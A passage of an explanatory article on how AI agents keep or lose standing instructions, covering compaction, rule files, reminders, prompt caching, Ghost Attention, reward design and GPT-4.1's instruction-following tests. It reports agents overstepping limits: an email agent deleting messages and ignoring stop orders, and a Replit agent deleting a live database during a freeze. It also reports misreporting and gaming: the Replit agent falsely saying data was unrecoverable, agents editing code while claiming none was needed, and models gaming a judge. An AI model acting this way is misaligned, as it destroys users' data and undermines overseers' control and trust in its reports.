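Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on a real case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reported that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process.

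The case shows that an agent can follow a rule in a small test and break it on the real job, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. A second Fortune article, Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, also relies on Yue's posts, so it doesn't independently confirm the diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

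Yue also sent three orders to stop within about two minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on, so Yue ran to the computer to stop it. Compaction probably doesn't explain why the agent carried on, because the messages were new. Either the model received them and didn't follow them, or the software didn't deliver them until the running commands had finished.

In the other incident, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The database belonged to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin said he had told the agent 11 times in capitals not to do something. It isn't clear that he was referring to the deletion, though people sometimes cite the incident as proof that repetition fails. A report in the AI Incident Database links the 11 instructions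 to unwanted code changes, and prints the quote just after a complaint that the agent had invented 4,000 users.

It is also unclear from the reports whether the freeze was still in the model's context when it ran the command. The agent said that it had panicked and had violated explicit instructions, but a model's account of its own motives is poor evidence. It had also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, and Lemkin restored it. The incident does show that the agent was able to delete live data and that the only safeguard was an instruction.

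### Rule files and their costs

Users usually deal with lost rules by keeping them in a file. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and many other coding agents read AGENTS.md. The file saves the user from retyping the rules and, if it's in the main folder, restores them after compaction. The agent may still break the rules, because Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, since longer files take up more context and reduce adherence.

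Controlled tests have not shown that these files help coding agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without them. The agents generally followed the instructions, but took more steps and cost more, with no significant change in how many tasks they solved. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, though the study was too small to rule out a gain of around ten points. Both studies mainly measured whether the code worked, and an agent could follow a rule like "ask before deleting anything" perfectly without changing that score. The results are therefore a reason to leave general project descriptions out of the file, but not to leave out rules.

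The bigger problem may be that agents follow their instruction file too closely. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects where the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its habits and forgets to update the file. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also changed working code to match the file, which broke the project's tests in 17 cases.

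This is some of the best evidence that current models follow a rule stated once. They followed it even though the existing code was full of examples that contradicted it, whereas in chats models often follow such examples instead. Xu and Wu attribute the difference to the code reaching the model as a tool's output, which models are trained to rank below instructions like those in the file. The tasks were short, so the result doesn't show that models would still follow the rule after hours of work.

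One sentence was then added to the user's personal rule file, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it and the documentation disagree. With it, they followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and the rewrites stopped. But in every project the documentation file was the outdated source. If a team documents a new convention before updating the old code, the same sentence would presumably make the agent follow the old convention. Keeping the documentation file up to date is safer, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining such files as carefully as configuration. Few teams seem to do this. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed since they were added.

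### Reminders during the task

The software can also insert reminders while the agent works. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, whenever the model stopped calling tools, the software sent a message telling it to take the next step and that it had plenty of time left. Rules tied to certain files work similarly, since Claude Code loads them just as Claude opens one of those files. For the inbox, the software could add "ask before deleting anything" after every 20 emails. Wang and colleagues' restatement test suggests that this would help but wouldn't be fully reliable.

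Some agents write their own reminders by keeping a task list and rewriting it after each step, which puts a fresh copy near the end of the context. There is indirect evidence that this preserves rules. In real coding histories, where agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of constraints, compared with almost none when the rule appeared only at the start. The drawbacks are that the model has to keep rewriting the list and that it chooses what goes on it. Because a task list has no obvious place for prohibitions, the user should probably ask for the rules to be at the top.

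Repeating a request for work is riskier than repeating a rule, because the agent may take it as a demand for more work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 60 small Java codebases that were already fairly clean. A simulated developer asked ten times for further refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and never said what was wrong. Across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, and later turns mainly added code.

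Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to decline on the 50 smallest programs, at about the third request on average. When the requests continued, it complied and went on to change almost seven times as many lines as the original programs contained. Agents also edited code in turns where they said it needed no changes. A keyword search flagged about 170 such turns, but the true number is uncertain because some of the matched phrases may have meant something else.

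Jiang and colleagues' result is a useful warning about reminders that contain a task. Sending "keep the code tidy" after every step could produce unnecessary edits, whereas "ask before deleting anything" gives the agent nothing extra to do. Adding "if nothing needs changing, say so and stop" might help, though the study didn't test it. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as deliberately demanding, and few real developers would ask ten times without giving a reason. One could also argue that an agent told to refactor should do so.

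### Caching and the position of a reminder

An agent resends its whole context to the model after every tool call, so the price depends heavily on prompt caching, which discounts text the provider has already processed. The provider stores the keys and values it computed for the opening of a prompt and reuses them while that opening is unchanged. Each token's keys and values depend only on the text up to and including that token, so text added later doesn't affect them, but changing a token means recomputing everything from that token on.

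Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, each with a context of about 100,000 tokens, at GPT-4.1's launch prices of $2.00 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. If the software adds new material only at the end, reading the context costs about $10. If a developer also puts the line "You have made 57 tool calls. Ask before deleting anything." at the very top, the cost rises to about $40, because the number changes with every call and nothing after it can come from the cache.

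Appending the same 30-token reminder to the end of the context after each of the 200 calls adds about 600,000 tokens of reading in total, which costs only roughly 30 cents at the cached price. The copies also add 6,000 tokens to the context, so compaction happens slightly sooner. Deleting each copy after use avoids this, and only the text after the deleted copy needs recomputing.

So it is best to put a permanent rule in the opening from the start, leave it unchanged, and put any reminders at the end. A developer who changes a rule halfway through can edit the system prompt, which means paying full price once for the whole context, or add the new rule as a message, which is cheap but puts it in the part that compaction summarises.

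*Claude Code Memory*, one user's notes on the product, reports that Claude Code compacts a session of over 200,000 tokens after about 54 idle minutes, before its cache expires. If so, the agent may lose a rule given in the chat while the user is away for an hour.

### Restoring the rule or enforcing it

The most direct fix is for the software to keep the user's rules outside the summary and paste them back in after every compaction. Chen tested this with about 47 tokens of rules, and violations fell from 30% to zero in all seven models. In a separate test, the agents completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when they had the uncompacted history, so restoring the rules didn't make them too cautious.

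Chen assumed that the rules had already been identified. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting constraints onto a list, which captured 90% to 95% of them. Adding the list to the summary raised accuracy on two-option questions about what the agent should do from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Zhu and Yuan found that an out-of-date reminder can make models return to the old version of a rule the user has changed, so a list like this also needs a way to remove rules.

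None of this helps when the model has the rule and ignores it. The developer then needs to enforce the rule in code, so that ordinary software checks the action before it happens. An inbox agent could have no delete tool at all, only one that adds emails to a list for the user to approve. In Claude Code, a hook can block a command, and an organisation can forbid certain actions in its settings, whatever the model decides. Replit's response to the 2025 deletion included measures like these. Its chief executive announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

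Enforcement takes work to set up, and it covers only what a program can recognise. Blocking a delete button is easy, but an agent that can run any command can also destroy a file by overwriting it. Approvals take the user's time, and a user who must confirm 400 deletions one at a time will soon stop reading them. The agent should present them in batches. No hook can reliably check a rule such as "be tactful when you decline an invitation", so that rule has to stay in the context, where the model might not follow it.

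## How post-training changes instruction following

Post-training can teach a model to keep following a rule it has read only once, at least for the kinds of rules it practises on. A developer may then not need to repeat the two-sentence limit in every message. But post-training can also lead a model to give answers that obey every rule without helping the customer.

### Ghost Attention

Meta tried to train away the need for repetition in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on a family of open models, describes early chat versions that stopped following an opening instruction, such as one to answer briefly, after a few turns. Meta's fix, Ghost Attention, uses repetition to create training data and then deletes the repetition. For the two-sentence limit, it would work like this:

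1. Take an existing conversation of ten turns and add "Answer in at most two sentences" to all ten user messages.
2. Have the latest version of the model answer the tenth message. It will probably comply, because the rule is in the message it is answering.
3. Delete the rule from every user message except the first.
4. Train the model to give the same answer to the edited conversation.

Training pairs conversations that state the rule once with answers the model generated when the rule appeared ten times. The idea comes from context distillation, which trains a model to behave the same way without a prompt as it does with one.

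The assistant's first nine answers may not follow the rule, and training on them would teach the model to ignore it. Meta therefore set the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) to zero for everything before the last turn, so the model learned only from the final answer. If the earlier answers did break the rule, the model also gained useful practice in obeying an instruction after a run of bad examples, which VerIFY's rule-breaking histories later showed to be hard.

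Meta's training instructions covered hobbies ("You enjoy tennis"), languages and public figures to imitate, and often combined them. Half the time, the researchers shortened the wording, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon". People then asked the trained model about its persona at different points in a conversation:

| Turn | Correct without Ghost Attention | Correct with Ghost Attention |
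|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The effect is very large, but the test was easy. Questions like "What is your favorite hobby?" only required the model to recall a fact about its persona, and Zhu and Yuan's experiments show that models can recite a rule while breaking it. The test covered only hobbies and public figures, both of which were in the training data, and every conversation fitted within 4,048 tokens. Meta reports the percentages but not the number of conversations they are based on.

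The evidence that Ghost Attention works for rules about how to answer is two printed conversations. The model always replied in haiku in one and in a single sentence in the other, though neither rule was in the training data. Less encouragingly, Li, Liu and colleagues saw Llama 2 70B drift from its system prompt within eight rounds. The chat model they tested had probably been trained with Ghost Attention, since Meta applied it partway through post-training.

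Ghost Attention trains a model only to keep following its first instruction, so the model might do so even after the developer replaces that instruction. Meta suggested adding training conversations in which the system message changes partway through.

### Rewards for following checkable rules

Ghost Attention gives the model one good answer to imitate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead has the model write several answers, which a program scores. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method to train models to follow instructions. They took requests from a public dataset and attached rules that a program can check, using a list of conflicting rules to avoid impossible combinations. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for those 16, then makes the tokens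 of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive. The assistant has three rules: use at most two sentences, never send the customer to support, and give a date. The model writes four answers:

- **A:** "Your refund will arrive on 3 May."
- **B:** "Your refund will arrive on 3 May. If it doesn't, ring our helpline."
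- **C:** Four sentences of apology that give no date and don't mention support.
- **D:** Four sentences of apology that give no date and end by telling the customer to contact support.

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if an answer follows every rule and 0 otherwise, while a partial reward is the fraction of rules the answer follows.

| Answer | Rules obeyed | All-or-nothing reward | Compared with average | Partial reward | Compared with average |
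|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Both rewards give A the highest score. The all-or-nothing reward scores B no higher than D, even though B answers the question. The partial reward makes B more likely, but B sends the customer to the helpline. A developer who cares most about the helpline rule could give it more weight, so that breaking it lowers the reward more than adding a third sentence does.

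The choice of reward matters more when the rules are hard. If the model hadn't written A, the other three answers would all earn 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, so none would be above or below average and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Suppose a model obeys each rule half the time, independently. With three rules, at least one of 16 answers follows every rule for 88% of prompts. With six rules, that falls to 22%, so nearly four prompts in five would teach the model nothing. A partial reward would still rank most of the answers to those prompts.

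Pyatkin and colleagues add up a weighted reward for each rule, which gives partial credit. *VISA* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions about images, rewards the fraction of rules obeyed. In *VISA*, an AI agent creates the training instructions and attaches a checker to each rule. These checkers filter the training data and later supply the reward.

Many rules can't be checked by a short program, so *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge all other rules, such as those about style. The code and the model each return 1 if the answer meets all the rules they check, and 0 if not.

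A rubric works the same way when it serves as a reward, and the model judge's answers to its yes/no questions become the score. The model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, as Meta's models did when they declared their own answers compliant. An inconsistent judge does limited damage in a test, but training gives a model thousands of chances to learn which of the judge's mistakes raise its score.

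### Rules the model hasn't practised

IFBench tests how far training on checkable rules carries over to new ones. Its 58 rule types don't appear in Pyatkin and colleagues' training data. The table compares the version of Tülu 3 8B they trained with the model's other post-training stages. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge the general quality of answers to ordinary requests.

| Post-training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
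|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then pairs of better and worse answers | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then Tülu's own final stage | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Or instead, reinforcement learning on checkable rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the last IFBench score.)

The model's score on unseen rule types rose from 25.5 to 44.6, which is good evidence that it learned something more general than its training rules. Scores rose from 7% to 48% on rules about words and from 13% to 37% on rules about sentences, but only from 45% to 53% on counting.

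Variety in the training data seems to help. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six rules did better than those trained on up to three, even though no prompt in either test has more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range than the test's worked about as well as training on the same range, and often better. A company that wants a model to follow a two-sentence limit reliably should probably train it on many different limits, including very short ones.

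It is less clear that reinforcement learning itself explains the gains on unseen rules. Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same prompts and checkers to build pairs of answers, one that obeyed every rule and one that didn't, and trained a model to prefer the first. Reinforcement learning beat this method by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but by only 1.3 points on the unseen rules in IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), a gap that could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts. The best run scored 44.6% on unseen rules, far above the 30.6% from this reinforcement learning run, so details of the training can matter as much as the method.

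Training on conversations had mixed results. Pyatkin and colleagues' multi-turn task asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer to obey a new rule. These are the IFBench scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three kinds of training:

| Training data | Single-turn test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn only | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn only | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Multi-turn training alone lowered the single-turn score by 11 points and didn't improve the multi-turn score on unseen rules. Mixing single-turn and multi-turn data gave the best results on both tests. None of this training teaches a model to keep following a rule from 40 turns ago, because the rule is always in the newest message. To train that skill with rewards, developers would need to state a rule at the start, let the conversation move on to other things, and score a later answer. Some of the conversations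 should include answers that broke the rule, since such answers hurt performance so much in VerIFY.

### Passing the check and missing the point

The gain came with a fall in AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues looked beyond extreme cases like the flower-shop answer made of repeated keywords by asking GPT-4.1 to rate how well answers met each request with its rules removed. GPT-4.1 rated answers from before the training higher. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice can't be a normal recipe, and a judge that hasn't seen the rule will mark it down. But AlpacaEval 2 consists of ordinary requests, so the drop in that score suggests that the model's answers did get worse.

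The researchers' remedy combines the rule checks with a general reward model. If *V* is the reward from the checks and *S* is the reward model's score for the answer, the final reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above a threshold,
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is at or below the threshold,
- *V* if *V* is 0 or less.

With one rule worth 1 point, a good answer that obeys it scores 2, but a nonsensical string of keywords that obeys it scores 0.5, which is more than the 0 for a good answer that breaks it. With three such rules, nonsense that obeys all of them scores 2.5 and a good answer that obeys two scores 3, so the formula favors quality more reliably when there are more rules.

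This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight. That description is fair for IFEval, but about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench, which tests unseen rules, disappeared. The run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run, so longer training might have recovered some of that gain.

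### Does reasoning help?

Training a model to reason before it answers could make it better or worse at following standing instructions. The reasoning often restates the request, which would repeat the instruction closer to the answer. But the reasoning can also run to thousands of tokens, which puts more text between the original instruction and the answer.

Two studies from May 2025 found that reasoning mostly made models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step before answering IFEval prompts. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. In some failures, the model focused on the content and overlooked a simple limit. In others, it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed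 to be entirely in another language. Reasoning helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" six times.

Scores fell much less for models trained to reason than for these models, which were prompted to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its built-in reasoning and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

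Li, Yu and colleagues also tried several remedies. The most reliable used a trained classifier to decide which prompts needed reasoning. It recovered much of the loss, but most models still scored slightly lower on IFEval than they did without reasoning. Having the model review and revise its own draft worked better for some of the stronger models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3%, both above their scores without reasoning.

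The other study, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), added one to three rules, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas, to each of 420 maths problems. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested. It followed 67.1% of the rules overall, and followed every rule in 50.7% of its answers. The study found that training for reasoning lowered compliance. Models followed rules better when they had to keep their working short, but they solved fewer problems.

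The effect of shortening the reasoning suggests that long reasoning somewhat reduces compliance. But part of the decline may occur because the training rewards only correct maths answers, and not following instructions such as rules about commas. Rewarding both might prevent the decline.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested the same models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models lost between 0.6 and 3.5 points. Of four Hunyuan models, three gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points and one stayed the same. Depending on the model, between 10% and 24% of the 541 prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. With that much switching, a model's score has to change by roughly 3 to 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of the nine models reached its own threshold.

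The type of rule made a bigger difference. Reasoning helped with rules that need planning across the whole answer, such as a word count, and hurt with precise rules that one stray character can break, such as a ban on commas or capitals. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on planning rules and lowered them by 8.5 on precise ones. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern could have arisen by chance, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same split. Longer final answers explain much of the loss on precise rules, which shrank to about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length.

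For limits on sentences and bans on particular words, the two kinds of rule closest to the customer-service company's, reasoning had no consistent effect.

Restating a rule in the reasoning also seemed to do little to help models follow it. Senthil Kumar used another model to score how closely any part of the reasoning matched the rule. For planning rules, such as word limits, the score was almost unrelated to whether the answer complied (a correlation of 0.02). In the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a fail on one of these rules, the reasoning matched the rule more closely than usual.

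### Reasoning in newer models

It is less clear whether the 2025 findings apply to the newest models, because Senthil Kumar tested small open models. Evidence from larger or newer models mostly favours reasoning. Compared with the same models without reasoning, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.2's scores in Camassa and Shiller's varied-answer conversations and Qwen3.5 27B's scores on ComplexIF. So the claim that reasoning generally lowers compliance now looks wrong, though reasoning may still lower compliance with particular rules.

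Scores that OpenAI published with GPT-4.1 suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of task tested. Of the five models compared, only o1 and o3-mini reason before answering. COLLIE tests writing under exact constraints, such as a set number of words.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| IFEval | 81.0% | 87.4% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 93.9% |
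| Multi-IF | 60.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| OpenAI's internal test, hard prompts | 29.2% | 49.1% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

The reasoning models lead GPT-4.1 by about 30 points on COLLIE but by no more than about 2 on OpenAI's internal test, which is based on real developers' uses. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, beats both reasoning models on the internal test. The models differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning. But the results are consistent with the idea that reasoning helps a model count words and helps less with the instructions developers typically write.

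### GPT-4.1 as a case

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with better instruction following as a main selling point. It beat GPT-4o by 19.9 percentage points on OpenAI's hard internal prompts, 9.9 on Multi-IF and 6.4 on IFEval. It still failed just over half of the hard prompts.

Not all of the gain can be attributed to post-training. According to the machine-made transcript of Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast episode published the day after the launch, the full-size model also had "a new mid train", an extra round of training between pre-training and post-training, and the smaller mini and nano models had new pre-training. The guests, Michelle Pokrass and Josh McGrath, who worked on the model's post-training at OpenAI, attributed a significant amount of the improvement to new post-training techniques. They also said that GPT-4.1 had taken on some of GPT-4.5's strength in following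 instructions. OpenAI is well placed to judge what caused the improvement, but outsiders can't determine how much each change contributed without a version of the model that had only one of them.

In the episode, Pokrass also corrected the claim in OpenAI's prompting guide that three short reminders raised GPT-4.1's software-repair score by close to 20%. Asked about one of the reminders, Pokrass said the improvement came from combining an effective set-up with better post-training, not from the prompt alone. (The transcript only numbers its speakers, but its summary attributes the discussion of prompting to Pokrass.) A model's training and its best prompt tend to develop together, so a gain from one often depends on the other.

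OpenAI also trained GPT-4.1 to pick out information from earlier messages in a conversation, which is closer to the skill a model needs to follow a standing instruction. Repeating instructions still helped it with long documents. On the podcast, a host asked whether post-training could make models work just as well with instructions only at the bottom. The reply, apparently from Pokrass, was "When we figure it out, we will do that."

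### More literal models

A model that follows instructions more closely may also read them more literally. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 says that earlier models inferred more of what a developer probably meant, and that prompts written for them may not work as well with GPT-4.1. Early testers noticed the same thing. In an interview with IT Brew, Pokrass called it "a very literal model" and advised people to be as specific as possible.

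The support rule shows how this could cause trouble. An older model might treat "Don't tell users to contact support" as covering the helpline too, while a more literal one might avoid the word "support" but give out the helpline number. The developer would consider this worse, although the newer model arguably follows the written rule more exactly. Writing "Don't send users to support, including by phone or email" would probably fix it, and OpenAI claims that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct GPT-4.1.

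Emphasis can cause problems for a similar reason. A developer who found that an older model ignored a rule might have put it in capitals and kept them once the result looked about right. Given the same capitals, a model trained to take every instruction more seriously might apply the support rule so strictly that it won't give a phone number to a customer who reports a burning battery.

OpenAI's public advice on emphasising instructions isn't entirely consistent. The guide warns that capitals, or incentives such as offers of a tip, could make GPT-4.1 follow the emphasised text "too strictly". Asked on the podcast whether developers should still use such tricks, Pokrass said that they wouldn't hurt the model's performance and that developers should find out what works best. Both statements could be true if capitals don't affect the model's general ability but make it apply the emphasised rule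 too rigidly. Pokrass may also simply have disagreed with the colleagues who wrote the guide. Neither source gives any measurements.

The same answer contains the phrase "just stated once and clearly", but the transcript is missing the start of the sentence. Pokrass may have been describing how GPT-4.1 behaves, what OpenAI was aiming for, or how developers should write prompts. Only the first would be evidence that stating an instruction once is enough.

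### Current advice on emphasis and repetition

OpenAI and Anthropic both now prefer plain wording to capitals for emphasis. Their advice on repetition depends more on the situation. Both favour leaner prompts for their newer models, but OpenAI still recommends putting instructions both before and after long documents for GPT-4.1, and Anthropic still recommends reminders in very long conversations. Developers can remove repetition from a system prompt and still use reminders later in a long conversation.

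A developer who switches models can start with a prompt that states each rule once, in plain words, and compare it with the old prompt on the same conversations. The test should include cases where a rule shouldn't apply, such as the burning battery. A test that checks only whether the model obeys may favor the version in capitals because it makes the model follow rules even where they don't apply.

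## How developer feedback becomes tests and training data

When a developer complains that a model ignores an instruction, the company that makes the model can write a test for the problem or train the model on the complaint. OpenAI has described in some detail how it wrote such tests for GPT-4.1. It has said much less about training on complaints, though other companies and researchers have published ways to do it.

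### One complaint, step by step

Suppose the customer-service company adds a rule to its system prompt telling the assistant to ask for the customer's name before their email. The assistant keeps asking for the email first, and the developer tells OpenAI that "it does my steps in the wrong order".

Many developer reports are vague. According to a machine-made summary of an interview for the channel redpointai, Michelle Pokrass gave "kind of weird in this one use case" as a typical complaint. OpenAI's researchers then have to write their own prompts to find out what is wrong.

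On the Latent Space podcast, Pokrass said that some developers opt in to share the prompts they send through the API. OpenAI removes identifying details, and its models sort the prompts by type. When developers complain about ordered instructions, the researchers can search the shared data for good examples and then work out how to grade the answers.

Automatic sorting makes mistakes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o mini labelled which user messages in just over 100 real conversations commented on the previous answer. It missed nearly two-thirds of these comments, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not comments on the previous answer. A newer model would probably do better, and a test needs only a few hundred examples, so the sorter doesn't have to find every one. But if it recognises rules about order only when they are worded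 "first… then…", the test will leave out rules like "Don't ask for an email until you know the name."

A program that checks whether the assistant asks for a name before an email could wrongly fail a good response. If a customer opens with "Hi, it's Sam", the assistant is right to go straight to the email. Pokrass said that many of the most interesting instructions are hard to grade, so public tests often leave them out.

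Before the launch, OpenAI also put early versions of GPT-4.1, under the code names Quasar Alpha and Optimus, on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Pokrass called the feedback from these trials very helpful but gave no example of a change it led to.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI based the six categories of its internal instruction-following test on what developers said mattered most to them:

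| Category | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|
| Format | Answer in XML, YAML or Markdown |
| Negative instructions | "Don't ask the user to contact support" |
| Ordered instructions | "First ask for the user's name, then ask for their email" |
| Required content | "Always include amount of protein when writing a nutrition plan" |
| Ranking | "Sort the response by population count" |
| Admitting ignorance (OpenAI calls it "overconfidence") | "If you do not know the answer, provide the support contact email" |

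The support rule and the last example would conflict if they were in the same system prompt. A developer who wants both has to say that the email address is an exception.

Each category has easy, medium and hard prompts, and OpenAI has published scores only for the hard ones.

A separate test measures how often a model that is asked to edit code also makes changes unrelated to the request. GPT-4o did this 9% of the time and GPT-4.1 did it 2% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many edits it tested. If it tested 100 per model, the difference between nine and two could just about be luck, but the same rates across 1,000 edits couldn't be. OpenAI also reports that users of Windsurf, a coding product, found GPT-4.1 about 50% less likely to repeat unnecessary edits, so the improvement is probably real.

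A model that changed nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unrequested edits, so the test is useful only alongside one that checks whether the model made the change the developer wanted.

### Did OpenAI train on the failures?

OpenAI has said that developer feedback shaped the tests and that the tests guided training. It hasn't said whether it trained GPT-4.1 on the failing prompts or on new examples modelled on them.

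| Stage | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Developers' feedback determined the six categories | How many developers raised each problem |
| Data | Developers opted in, and OpenAI removed identifying details | How much data there was |
| Selection | Models sorted the prompts, and researchers looked for good examples | Whether they kept only prompts that an earlier model had failed |
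| Grading | Many instructions are hard to grade | The grader and its error rate |
| Scores | Results on hard prompts for eight models | The prompts, their number, and the easy and medium results |
| Training | Researchers tracked the unrequested-edits score during training | Whether test prompts or similar ones were in the training data |

OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to follow formats for returning only the changed lines of a file and to pick out information from earlier messages, but it doesn't describe the examples it used. Discussing the unrequested-edits test with Latent Space, Pokrass said the team "made sure to track it and improve it during training too". The team may have added examples of making only the requested edits, or it may just have rejected versions of the model that scored badly.

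OpenAI's current terms allow it to use data that developers share for either testing or training. Its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says that shared data will help to measure quality and "inform future evaluation and training of models". This permission isn't evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on such data.

The published scores contain a hint, though. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family, did worse than GPT-4o on the public instruction-following tests and slightly better on OpenAI's own:

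| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, hard prompts | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| IFEval | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Multi-IF | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| COLLIE | 50.2% | 42.5% |
| MultiChallenge | 27.8% | 15.0% |

We would expect this if OpenAI had trained the new models on the kinds of instruction in its internal test. But if the researchers chose hard prompts because GPT-4o had failed them, GPT-4o would score badly on them regardless of how OpenAI trained the new models.

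### Why some cases must stay out of training

Suppose the test for ordered instructions has 200 prompts and the model passes 50% of them. The researchers train on all 200, with correct answers, and the next model passes 95%. It may have learned to follow steps in order, or only what to do in those 200 cases, in which case it might still fail 40% of the prompts that new developers write. The test score could be 95% either way, so the company may announce a fix that its customers don't notice.

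To avoid testing a model on the same failures it was trained on, the failures developers report can be divided into a training set and a test set before training. Dividing them by developer is safer than dividing them by prompt, because one company's system prompt can appear in thousands of requests. If those requests are split between the two sets, the model is tested on a system prompt it was trained on. Complaints that arrive after training ends make an even better test.

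A score can also be too high even when nobody has trained on the test. Suppose researchers produce 20 versions of a model that would each pass 50% of such prompts in the long run, and release the one that scores best on the 200. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, so the released version will appear to pass about 57%. The real effect would be smaller because all 20 versions answer the same prompts, but the final figure should still come from prompts that weren't used to choose the version.

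When a host of the podcast asked about a public benchmark whose creator had joined OpenAI, Pokrass replied that test writers and model developers shouldn't collaborate too much, so that the tests stay objective. That's a good rule, but Pokrass's account of the unrequested-edits test suggests that one team both wrote that test and used it to improve the model.

### Training on users' corrections

Users often say what is wrong with an answer in their next message, and several groups have trained models directly on these replies. The method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, doesn't need anyone to write a better answer or give a grade:

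1. Take a real conversation in which a user replied to the model's answer.
2. Calculate how likely the model was to write each token of that answer.
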